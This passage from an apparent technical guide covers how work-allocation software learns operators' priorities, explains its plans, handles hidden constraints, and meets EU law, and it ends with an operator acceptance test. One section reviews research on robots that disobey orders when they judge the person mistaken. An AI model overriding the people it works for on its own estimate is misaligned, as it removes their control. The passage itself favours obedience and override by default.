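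The robot needs a model of how people respond to advice. In this one, the person follows the recommendation without further thought with probability t, which stands for their trust in the robot. Otherwise they decide for themselves, and usually but not always pick the option that costs them less. If waiting has an expected cost of C₁ and going in has an expected cost of C₂, a person deciding alone waits with probability

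q = exp(−κC₁) / [exp(−κC₁) + exp(−κC₂)].

The number κ measures how consistently the person chooses. At κ = 0 they choose at random, and at high values they almost always pick the option with the smaller loss. If the robot recommends going in, the person rejects the advice with probability (1 − t)q and follows it with probability t + (1 − t)(1 − q).

The robot then applies Bayes' rule. For each possible value of w, it multiplies its current belief by the probability of what the person just did, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

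Suppose the robot considers only two values, 0.5 and 0.8, and assigns them equal probability. The chance of a threat is 50%, trust is 0.5, κ is 1, and the possible losses are 10 points of health or 10 points of time, as before. The robot recommends going in, and the person waits.

| | If w = 0.5 | If w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of going in | 2.5 | 4 |
| Expected cost of waiting | 5 | 2 |
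| Chance of waiting when deciding alone | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Chance of rejecting the advice | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Robot's belief afterwards | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The robot uses the average as its estimate, so the estimate rises from 0.65 to 0.776. By the earlier rule, a person with a weight of 0.65 should wait when the chance of a threat exceeds 54%, and one with a weight of 0.776 should wait when it exceeds 29%. If the robot adopts the new estimate and considers only the current site, it will recommend waiting the next time the chance is 50%.

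If the person had followed the advice, the probability the robot assigned to 0.8 would have fallen only from 50% to 37%. With trust at 0.9, it would have fallen only to 48%, because someone that trusting would probably have gone in regardless of their priorities. An allocator that learns this way gets most of its information from overrides and almost none from operators who approve everything.

### When adapting helps

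Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested three robots in two experiments. Each student completed three missions of 40 sites, one with each robot. One robot assumed that the student shared its weights. Another estimated the student's weights and used them to predict the student's trust and choices, but still based its advice on its own weights. The third adopted the student's estimated weights as its own.

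In the first experiment, with 30 students, the estimate started from data on similar people who had used the same simulation and mostly prioritized health over time. In the second experiment, with 24 students, which Bhat and colleagues (2024) also report, the robot started by treating every weight as equally likely.

| | Assumed shared weights | Learned but kept its own | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
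| Good starting estimate: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Good starting estimate: intention to rely (seven-point scale) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| No starting estimate: average trust | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| No starting estimate: trust at the end of the mission | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| No starting estimate: intention to rely | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |

Adapting brought no measurable benefit when the starting estimate was good. Students were significantly less willing to rely on the adapting robot than on the one that assumed shared weights. The researchers suggest that the small adjustments may have made the robot harder to predict, but did not test this.

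Adapting raised trust when the robot had no starting estimate of the students' weights. Trust in the robot that assumed shared weights averaged 0.42 across the 40 sites but ended at 0.33. Learning the students' weights without acting on them hardly helped. Team performance did not differ significantly between the robots in either experiment.

Students in the first experiment trusted the robot that never learned (0.73) more than students in the second trusted the adapting robot (0.65). The comparison is rough because the students were different, but it suggests that an organisation with good records should use them to improve its fixed weights before adopting a system that keeps changing them. The case for adapting is stronger where operators differ widely. These students were fairly uniform, and they had only two goals to weigh and two actions to choose from.

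### Learning how experts schedule

A ward manager or dispatcher chooses among many possible actions. Standard inverse reinforcement learning has to solve the planning problem again for each new guess at the weights, which becomes impractical with hundreds of tasks. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018) avoid this in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* by learning a policy, a rule for what to schedule next, without estimating an objective function. They cite earlier findings that experts can readily list the factors they consider but struggle to explain how they combine them.

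The method learns from the expert's implicit comparisons. Suppose a dispatcher has three repairs waiting and sends a crew to the first. The software records how that repair differs from each of the others in deadline, distance and so on. It labels these two differences "preferred" and their reverses "not preferred", so one decision yields four training examples. It learns from many such examples to predict which of any two tasks the expert would choose. To build a schedule, it picks the task that does best against all the others, and a second predictor decides whether to start that task now or wait.

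Because the software compares two tasks at a time, it can learn from a day with 10 repairs and then schedule a day with 30. On artificial problems with 20 tasks and two workers, it made at least 90% of decisions correctly on average after seeing five perfect schedules. It also reached that level after seeing 15 schedules from a simulated expert who chose wrongly a fifth of the time.

The researchers also tested the method on a naval game in which players launch decoys to divert missiles. The learned policy averaged 87,540 points, compared with 74,728 for the human players, and beat the average player in 12 of 16 scenarios. Part of this advantage came from training the policy only on games in which the player saved the ship, whereas the human average also included failures.

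The hospital test is closer to an operator's work. On a labour ward in Boston, a "resource nurse" assigns patients to rooms and nurses. Seven of these nurses spent a total of two and a half hours in a simulation of the ward and made more than 3,000 decisions. Fifteen other nurses then used the simulation while the software advised them. They accepted 114 of 129 recommendations that the policy ranked best, and rejected 112 of 127 that it ranked worst or that broke the ward's rules. The nurses clearly agreed with the policy about good and bad choices, but the test doesn't show whether they would have agreed about the best and second-best, where different priorities would matter most.

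Some rejections occurred because the software's data didn't show that one room had cardiac monitoring equipment, so the software sometimes recommended a less suitable room for a patient with heart trouble. The researchers learned about the room from the nurses afterwards.

Gombolay and colleagues also use the learned policy to speed up an ordinary solver. The policy produces a decent schedule, and the solver uses that schedule's score to discard worse options early. On the naval problem, this found the best plan up to 9.5 times faster. The solver still maximises the formula that someone wrote into it, so the experts' knowledge speeds up the search without changing which plan counts as best. This method would therefore not resolve a mismatch over goals.

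Pooling several operators' decisions can produce weights that suit none of them. If the day dispatcher weighs district A at 0.8 and the night dispatcher weighs it at 0.4, for example, the average is 0.6. The method by Shah and colleagues, described earlier, learns separate weights for each type of person. It alternates between estimating how likely each record is to come from each type and re-estimating each type's weights and the constraints that everyone shares. It needs enough records to tell the types apart, and somebody has to decide how many types to look for.

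### Explaining while learning

An operator who understands a proposal can give more useful feedback on it. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a game with 135 participants. Each participant commanded three robot scouts crossing unknown terrain. The researchers told the participant, but not the scouts, how much weight to put on saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. In each round, every scout proposed a move, and the participant accepted or rejected it. The scouts used these answers to estimate the weights.

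One group saw only the proposals. A second also saw one sentence about each proposal's benefits. A third saw each proposal's benefits and drawbacks, along with the scouts' current estimate of the weights. The researchers measured how well the scouts' ranking of the four goals matched the true one, on a scale where 1 is the same order, 0 is no relation and −1 is the reverse. The scouts reached about 0.2 with proposals alone, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, 0.2 means 60% of pairs of goals were in the right order, and 0.5 means 75% were.

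Both kinds of explanation helped the scouts learn, with no significant difference between them. Full explanations also helped participants tell more accurately what the scouts had inferred so far. Participants who saw only proposals got no better at this during the game. This supports the earlier argument that watching an allocator's plans may not reveal its priorities, although the game was short.

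Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached their destination, so participants had little reason to distrust them.

The scouts also assumed that each answer was a deliberate lesson, chosen because it would teach them more than the alternatives, which may not be true at work. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), which describes the underlying method, reports that such a learner reads too much into its data when the teacher doesn't choose examples that way. A dispatcher who changes a plan is usually trying to get crews on the road, so an allocator probably shouldn't treat the change as a lesson.

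### Showing people the learned weights

Another way to catch errors is to display the estimate and let the operator correct it. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah tested ways to display a reward function. Showing people the function directly worked well whether it had few features or many. But full or nearly full information also increased workload, and people understood less as the number of features grew. Abstractions, which group related features, were the next most effective and reduced workload in complex cases.

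Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, looked for a way to produce these groupings automatically. Their method maximises

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z),

where X is the full set of features, Y the reward and Z the simplified version that people see. The first term measures how much the simplified version reveals about the reward, and the second how much detail it retains. A higher β gives a coarser summary. Suppose an allocator gives four equally common types of repair 10, 9, 2 and 1 points. Grouping them as "urgent", worth about 9.5, and "routine", worth about 1.5, halves the detail from two bits to one and misstates each value by only half a point.

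In experiments in two simulated settings, more detailed summaries were associated with higher workload, and less accurate summaries with a poorer understanding of the features. In one setting, accuracy was not significantly related to how well people could predict good behaviour. The researchers attribute this to how they drew the summaries.

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, divides agreement between a person and a machine into two components. Feature alignment is how closely their features and weights match, and policy alignment is how closely their behaviour matches. The capped and reweighted allocators described earlier have perfect policy alignment on a 10-hour day but imperfect feature alignment, because their weights differ.

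These experiments measured whether people understood a reward function, not whether they then improved it. The scout game is better evidence that explanation improves learning, but its participants could see the correct weights on screen throughout, which a dispatcher cannot.

### When the operator knows a limit that the allocator doesn't

Until now, the allocator's model has included the cap on district A, which the dispatcher could not see. Now suppose the dispatcher knows that a permit allows only 6 hours in A, but the allocator, which is learning the dispatcher's weights, has no record of the permit. The dispatcher's actual weights are 0.8 and 0.2. On every 10-hour day, the dispatcher chooses (6, 4), the best plan the permit allows. The allocator treats this as a free choice among all plans that use 10 hours, so it infers weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

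Repeated observations make the allocator more confident in its mistake. Suppose it considers only the weights 0.6 and 0.8, starts with equal belief in each, and assumes that the dispatcher could have chosen either (6, 4) or (8, 2). With κ = 10, the choice model from the search mission gives (6, 4) a probability of 0.74 if the weight is 0.6 and 0.29 if it is 0.8. The allocator's belief in 0.6 rises to 72% after one day and above 99% after five identical days. If the allocator had known that (8, 2) was forbidden, it would have treated (6, 4) as the only option, and its belief in each weight would have stayed at 50%.

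The error may go unnoticed while every day has 10 hours. When the permit office lifts the limit, the allocator keeps proposing (6, 4), although the dispatcher now wants (8, 2). The learned weights also fail while the permit still applies.

| Conditions | Dispatcher wants (A, B) | Allocator proposes (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours, permit in force | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| 7 hours, permit in force | (5.6, 1.4) | (4.2, 2.8) |
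| 20 hours, permit in force | (6, 14) | (12, 8) |
| 10 hours, permit lifted | (8, 2) | (6, 4) |

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study the general problem of a learner being wrong about the options a person had. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

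In Freedman and colleagues' simulated grids, the median loss was zero for every type of error they tried, because the wrong belief usually did not change the robot's best route. The worst losses came when the person's real options only partly overlapped with the ones the robot assumed and did not include the best option. Some of those losses were about ten times the largest losses from related errors. A dispatcher could create this situation by obeying an unrecorded permit and borrowing a crew from another depot, which the allocator's model treats as impossible. Freedman and colleagues note that a choice the model rules out is at least easy to detect, and suggest that the robot then fall back on a safe default instead of learning from it.

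More varied records help, as they do when a person studies an allocator. On a 7-hour day the permit doesn't bind, so the dispatcher's choice of (5.6, 1.4) reveals the true weights. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a reward learned from sufficiently different environments can carry over to new ones, but warns that the measured features inevitably miss some of what experts care about.

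It would be quicker for the allocator to ask the dispatcher why they changed the plan. When the dispatcher changes (8, 2) to (6, 4), the screen could offer two buttons, "not allowed" and "not what I want". The first answer should add a constraint, and only the second should change the weights. The allocator could also report that its estimate for district A has dropped from 80% to 60%. A dispatcher whose priorities haven't changed would see at once that something is wrong.

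Neither step helps if the operator's real aim differs from the organisation's. An allocator that learned from the Amazon managers who kept extra staff in their own areas would learn to overstaff those areas.

### Asking for comparisons

An allocator can also learn by offering the operator two plans and asking which is better. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) does this for problems such as scheduling and routing. After each answer, the program re-estimates the weight of each objective. It assumes that people choose the higher-scoring plan more often when the difference in scores is larger, so a single inconsistent answer does not rule out the correct weights.

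With the crew-hours formula, the allocator needs only a few questions to learn the dispatcher's priorities. The table assumes the dispatcher gives A a weight of 0.8 and always answers consistently.

| Question | Answer | Implied weight on A |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) or (6, 4)? | (8, 2) | above 0.71 |
| (9, 1) or (8, 2)? | (8, 2) | below 0.85 |
| (8, 2) or (7, 3)? | (8, 2) | above 0.75 |

After three answers, the weight must lie between 0.75 and 0.85, and the dispatcher never has to think about a number. This method also reduces the permit problem, because the dispatcher chooses between two options the allocator offered. The allocator still has to state in the question that both plans are allowed. Otherwise, a dispatcher who remembers the permit will choose (6, 4) over (8, 2), and the allocator will make the same mistake as before.

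Questions are most useful where the operator's past choices reveal least about their priorities. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that people demonstrating a task may neglect parts of it because they are distracted or inexperienced, or because those parts are physically difficult. Its model therefore includes a separate measure of how carefully the person attends to each feature. For example, a dispatcher whose choices are erratic about fuel use may be overlooking fuel rather than indifferent to it. The robot states in words what it has inferred about the person's preferences so that they can correct it.

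### Describing priorities in words

Language models let operators explain their priorities instead of revealing them through choices. *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that discusses a task with the user and turns vague wishes into candidate items, preference scores and constraints. An ordinary solver then uses these to find a plan. In a user study on trip planning, the system produced better plans than conventional methods or prompting a language model did.

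Describing preferences in words is especially useful when there are too many options to compare. A student choosing five courses from 30 has 142,506 possible combinations. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) lets students describe what they want in ordinary language, including opinions about whole categories of courses. A language model then answers the allocation system's questions for them. This saves students effort, but the allocation depends on how well the model infers preferences they never mentioned.

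*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) supports leaving the search to a solver. The language models it tested were unreliable at finding the best plan by reasoning alone, but good at translating stated preferences and constraints into code. The solver then looked for a plan that met every hard constraint and satisfied the weighted preferences as far as possible. Stronger models may find good plans unaided, but an explicit list of constraints and weights would still let an operator check how the model had interpreted their priorities.

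Such a list can separate constraints from priorities, which a choice of plan doesn't do. A dispatcher might write, "No more than 6 hours in A until the permit changes, but A still comes first." The first half is a hard constraint with a condition for removing it, and the second half is a priority. An allocator could infer neither from the plan (6, 4) alone. Even with the dispatcher's sentence, it would need a comparison or two to learn whether "comes first" means a weight of 0.7 or 0.9.

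## Deciding who may see and change which constraints, and testing the result

An organisation has to decide, for each constraint, whether operators should see it and whether they may change it. A dispatcher who can type "no more than 6 hours in A" into the allocator can also type "no more than 12". If the 6-hour limit came from a permit, the change could send crews to work illegally, but if a programmer added it to speed up the search, the change may do no harm.

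### Five kinds of constraint

The table suggests a default for each kind.

| Kind of constraint | Example | What the operator sees | What the operator may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | The drive to district A takes two hours | The limit and the figure behind it | The figure, if today's is different |
| Safety or legal rule | A permit allows 6 hours in A | The limit, its source and its expiry date | Nothing, except through an emergency procedure |
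| Another person's private circumstances | A crew member can't work nights for medical reasons | When the person is unavailable, but not why | Nothing |
| Management's budget limit | Crews may work 20 hours of overtime a week | The limit and its shadow price | A small margin, beyond which a manager decides |
| Designer's convenience | Crews stay in one region because the software plans each region separately | The limit and a note that it is a shortcut | The whole limit, for a particular plan |

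Editing a travel time doesn't change how long the drive takes, but an operator may be the first to hear that a road has closed and should therefore be able to correct the figure. Each correction should have an end date, because one that stays in place after the road reopens could become a hidden constraint.

Hiding the reason for someone's absence doesn't always protect their privacy. In a crew of three, colleagues may be able to guess a person's religion from "unavailable on Friday afternoons". The allocator could instead show only that the crew is one person short.

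The shadow price of a budget limit helps the manager as much as the operator, because a manager who set a limit of 20 hours of overtime may not know what a 21st hour would achieve. Constraints that designers added for convenience can be harder to waive than they look, because software that plans each region separately can't search for a plan that crosses regional boundaries. The operator may have to make that part of the plan by hand and have the software check it against the other constraints.

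The sorting can also go wrong, because a manager's target can look the same as a legal limit in the model. Each constraint should therefore have a named owner, a reason and a review date. If nobody can find the owner, it is safer to keep the constraint in force and mark it "unconfirmed", since it may be a forgotten safety rule.

### Why the operator should not always have the last word

Operators make mistakes, and an allocator that carries out every instruction will carry out the mistaken ones too. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. The second robot estimates how much weight the person puts on each measurable feature of an action, then takes the action with the highest estimated value. Its autonomy advantage is

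Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(person's order)],

where R is the true value to the person and E means the average. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. The paper proves that if the robot's model of the person is accurate, the best version of the second robot never has a negative advantage, and that this version obeys every order only if the person never errs. The less reliable the person, the more the robot eventually gains, although it also learns more slowly from them.

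The result depends on the model being accurate. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that left out features the person cared about. These robots disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more often and still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

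The crew-hours example shows what is at stake. Suppose there is no cap, and a dispatcher who has approved (8, 2) for months suddenly orders (2, 8). If the dispatcher typed the numbers in the wrong order, obeying lowers the score from 1.80 to 0.97, a loss of 0.83. But the dispatcher may know that a flood has left only two hours of useful work in A. In that case (8, 2) is equivalent to (2, 2), which scores 0.69, and disobeying loses 0.28. If p is the chance of a typing error, disobeying is better on average when

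0.83p > 0.28(1 − p), or p > 0.25.

An allocator with no data on floods would probably overestimate p. Unlike the robots in the paper, it can also ask the operator, "Did you mean (8, 2)?" Asking takes a few seconds and leads to the right plan in both cases.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model lacks a feature. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen each ordered action itself after learning from that order alone. With the learning method they recommend, its choice should nearly always match the order. If it often doesn't, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

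However, the check would not catch an unrecorded permit. Any plan that uses all 10 hours is best for some pair of weights, so an order of (6, 4) would pass. Only an order that wastes hours, such as (6, 2), would fail. The study by Freedman and colleagues in the previous section deals with this kind of error.

Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable. This supports letting operators override an allocator's plans by default.

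Their argument assumes that the person and the robot want the same thing and that nobody else's interests count. But residents, crew members and the permit office also have a stake in the dispatcher's plan. Even a dispatcher who never makes a mistake should not be able to trade away a colleague's rest or ignore a permit, so the table gives operators little power over legal rules and other people's circumstances.

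#### When people game the criteria

Showing people the criteria also has a drawback, because they may change what they report to get a better result. Suppose an allocator puts urgent repairs first, and each depot decides which of its own repairs to label urgent. There are 50 repairs, 10 of them truly urgent, and crews can complete 20 today. If the depots label repairs honestly, crews complete all 10 urgent ones. If the depots learn the rule and label everything urgent, the allocator can only choose at random, and crews complete an average of 4 of the 10 truly urgent repairs.

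Secrecy is a weak defence because depots can work out the rule from which repairs get done, and depots that keep labelling honestly lose out. It is better to use information that depots don't control, such as the number of customers without power, and to check a sample of labels. An organisation could still keep some details private, such as how it selects the sample.

### What EU law requires as of December 2026

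Some companies are legally required to disclose part of how their allocators work. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise paid work through apps or websites, such as food-delivery and ride-hailing platforms. Under Article 9, they must tell workers the main parameters that their automated decision-making systems take into account, and the relative importance of those parameters. The rule applies to software that assigns work, even if a person makes the final decision with its support.

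Workers must receive this information in plain language by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. Their representatives must receive a more detailed version before the platform starts using the system.

The relative importance of parameters resembles the weights in an objective function, but weights don't explain every plan. In the crew-hours case, a company could truthfully report weights of 80% for A and 20% for B, but nobody could work out from those weights why the allocator returned (6, 4). The directive doesn't define "main parameters", so a company might argue that the cap isn't one.

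Article 11 partly fills the gap by giving workers a right to an explanation of any individual decision the system takes or supports. They can also discuss the facts and reasons behind it with a contact person. If a platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the date the decision takes effect. It has two weeks to answer a request for a review.

Article 7 of the directive also bars platforms from using automated systems to infer a worker's health, religion or trade union membership, among other things. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough trained staff with the authority to override automated decisions, and to evaluate the effects of those decisions on workers at least every two years. The directive protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. This protection would matter at a company that treats a fall in overrides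 as a success, as in the Amazon documents.

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and the deadline for passing them was 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by EUobserver. Some others have adopted parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that in late November eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft. The European Commission can now start proceedings against late countries, which may end in fines, but for now most platform workers in the EU can't rely on a complete national version of these rules.

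#### The AI Act

The EU AI Act applies directly in member states, but its main requirements cover only systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that dispatch emergency services or allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. An allocator that only divides repair hours between districts may not qualify as high-risk.

In its current wording, the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the supplier of a high-risk system to give the organisation that uses it clear instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, and the information needed to interpret its output. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely.

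Neither article explicitly requires the software to name the constraint that shaped a plan, so a supplier might try to comply by providing a manual that describes the constraints in general terms. But a dispatcher who reads (6, 4) as a preference for district B has not interpreted the output correctly. To meet the aim of Article 14, an organisation needs to check what its operators understand.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. However, if the system is intended for public authorities, its suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

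The same regulation adds a list of AI technologies, used to classify the bodies that assess high-risk systems, which includes "AI systems based on search and optimisation". This suggests that the Act can cover an allocator that searches for plans rather than learning from data, though the entry doesn't mean that every optimisation program is an AI system.

### From a design guide to requirements

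Engineers need more specific requirements than these laws provide. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) collects general requirements from published research for MITRE, a US organisation that runs research centres for the federal government. Two of its themes are observability, which means that people can tell what the software is doing and how it reached its results, and directability, which means that they can redirect it.

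The guide's requirements are deliberately general, and the guide advises developers to adapt them after interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role. The table adapts seven of the requirements to the crew-hours allocator. The first three help the dispatcher see what shaped the plan, and the other four help the dispatcher change it.

| General requirement | Version for the allocator |
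|---|---|
| Alert the operator to constraints | Each plan names the constraint that changed it most |
| Report information the software did not consider | The screen lists known gaps, such as road closures since the last map update |
| Show when information was last updated | Each limit shows when its owner last confirmed it |
| Let the operator change priorities | The dispatcher can change a district's weight, and a message gives the reason if the plan stays the same |
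| Make it simple to enter constraints | The dispatcher can enter "A can take 5 hours today" in under a minute |
| Support what-if queries | The dispatcher can compare plans under different limits before any crew moves |
| Let the operator exceed normal limits when necessary | An emergency procedure lifts one limit for one plan and records who used it and why |

McDermott and colleagues warn that their requirements may contradict each other, because no single system needs all of them. The last row conflicts with a strict reading of the permit. If a storm cuts power to a hospital in district A, a dispatcher may be right to send crews for longer than 6 hours and explain it to the permit office afterwards. The organisation should decide in advance who can authorise such exceptions and for which limits. No procedure can lift a physical limit, and an organisation may decide that some safety limits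 should have no exceptions either.

#### What users of IMPACT could not see

The guide includes results from a trial of its evaluation questions on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for commanding several unmanned vehicles. US military laboratories and partners in allied countries developed the prototype. Operators call "plays", as in the Playbook system described earlier, and software agents determine how to carry them out.

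In July 2017, the evaluators asked which parts of the system were easy to observe and direct, and which needed work. One success was a green progress bar that showed how far an agent had got and described its current step, such as "retrieving routes". But operators also needed to see why an agent could not meet the soft constraints they had selected, and why some plays had started automatically.

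The evaluators could therefore see the agents' activity but not the reasons for their results. A dispatcher would be in the same position if a screen displayed "searching for the best plan" and then (6, 4). The guide presents only an excerpt of the results and does not report how many people raised each problem or whether fixing it improved their decisions. Still, it shows that experienced evaluators of a real prototype had trouble with hidden constraints, even though the operators had chosen the soft constraints themselves.

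McDermott and colleagues recommend asking the questions in an interview. They had designed them as a written form, but in the trial the answers became shorter and less useful as people worked through it.

Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, applied the guide's interview method to MACHINA, an allocator that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes for the US Space Force. Users wanted to know which objectives a schedule was based on. One asked for a preview button because observations fail for "a variety of reasons not obvious to the users".

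The people interviewed did not want the software to set priorities, since people may know about political events or a change in the commander's intentions that the software can't consider. The scheduler would handle physical limits, such as which telescopes can see an object at a given time. This division fits the table of defaults, but it is based on what only a few people said they would trust, and the researchers did not measure whether it produced better schedules.

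### An acceptance test

Interviews and ratings show what operators want, but an operator can be satisfied with an allocator and still misunderstand it. An organisation can test operators' understanding before putting the allocator into use. The test below has three parts, and its numbers are suggestions.

The tester prepares 12 cases that differ enough for rival explanations to predict different plans. In about half of them, a constraint other than the day's total hours should bind. The operator first sees only the inputs for each case and writes down the plan they expect. The tester collects all 12 predictions before revealing any plans, so that the operator can't learn from earlier answers.

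The operator then sees each plan on the normal screen, with whatever explanations the allocator usually provides, and answers two questions. Which constraint, if any, is binding apart from the total hours? If the total stays the same, would changing district A's weight, changing a limit, or neither give A more time? If the answer is a limit, the operator also has to name who may change it. "Neither" is correct when, for example, a flood has left no more useful work to do in A.

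Each part has its own score.

- The prediction score is the share of cases in which the operator puts no more than 5% of the hours in the wrong district. If the operator predicts a and b, the allocator returns a′ and b′, and there are H hours in total, the misplaced share is (|a − a′| + |b − b′|) / 2H.
- The constraint score is the share of cases with a binding constraint in which the operator names it correctly, minus the share of the other cases in which the operator names one anyway. Someone who answers "the permit" every time therefore scores no more than 0.
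- The control score is the share of cases in which the operator chooses a control that would work and, for a limit, names the right person or office.

Suppose the allocator uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and caps A at 6 hours, but the screen shows only the plans. The dispatcher believes throughout that the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and that there is no cap.

| Hours | Dispatcher predicts (A, B) | Allocator returns (A, B) | Misplaced share | Binding constraint named correctly? | Working control chosen? |
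|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (3, 2) | (4, 1) | 20% | Yes, none | Yes, the weight |
| 7 | (4.2, 2.8) | (5.6, 1.4) | 20% | Yes, none | Yes, the weight |
| 10 | (6, 4) | (6, 4) | 0% | No | No |
| 20 | (12, 8) | (6, 14) | 30% | No | No |

The prediction score is 0.25, the constraint score is 0 and the control score is 0.5. On the 10-hour day, the dispatcher predicts the plan perfectly but gets the other two answers wrong.

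The right remedy depends on the pattern of scores. An operator who scores low on prediction but high on the other two parts can't anticipate the allocator's plans but can understand them on screen, which may be enough for the job. An operator who can name the constraint but not the control knows about the permit but will still push the slider instead of calling the permit office. If most operators fail the same case, the organisation should change the display, but if only one does, that person may need more training.

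The organisation should set the pass mark before anyone takes the test. Someone guessing among the three possible controls would get at least 8 of 12 right only about 2% of the time, so 8 is a reasonable minimum for showing that an operator isn't guessing. That minimum is too low where a mistake could hurt someone. A wrong answer on a safety limit should count as a failure whatever the total.

A few extra cases should contain a planted error, such as a lapsed permit. The operator passes these by objecting to the plan. These cases need a separate score, because an operator can correctly name every constraint in the model without noticing that one is out of date.

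#### Repeating the test

The organisation should repeat the test after, say, three months and a year of use, with new cases of the same kind so that nobody can rely on memory. If scores have risen, the cause may be experience with the allocator or just practice with the test. Comparing these operators with colleagues who have used the allocator for as long but are taking the test for the first time would help to separate the two. If scores have fallen, operators may have stopped reading the explanations, or the allocator may have changed without their noticing.

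Operators need a new test after every change to the allocator, including changes to its data. The tester can run the old cases through the new version and use the ones whose correct answers have changed. For example, if the permit office raises the cap from 6 hours to 12, the 7-hour plan stays the same, but the 10-hour plan changes from (6, 4) to (8, 2) and the 20-hour plan from (6, 14) to (12, 8). An operator who still predicts (6, 4) for the 10-hour case has missed the change or not understood it.

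If an allocator learns its weights from operators' decisions, its settings may change every day, which is too often to retest the staff each time. The software can instead run the test cases every night and alert the tester when any plan, binding constraint or working control differs from the one in the last test that operators took. Comparing results only with the previous night's would miss a weight that drifts from 0.8 to 0.6 over a few months in steps too small to notice.
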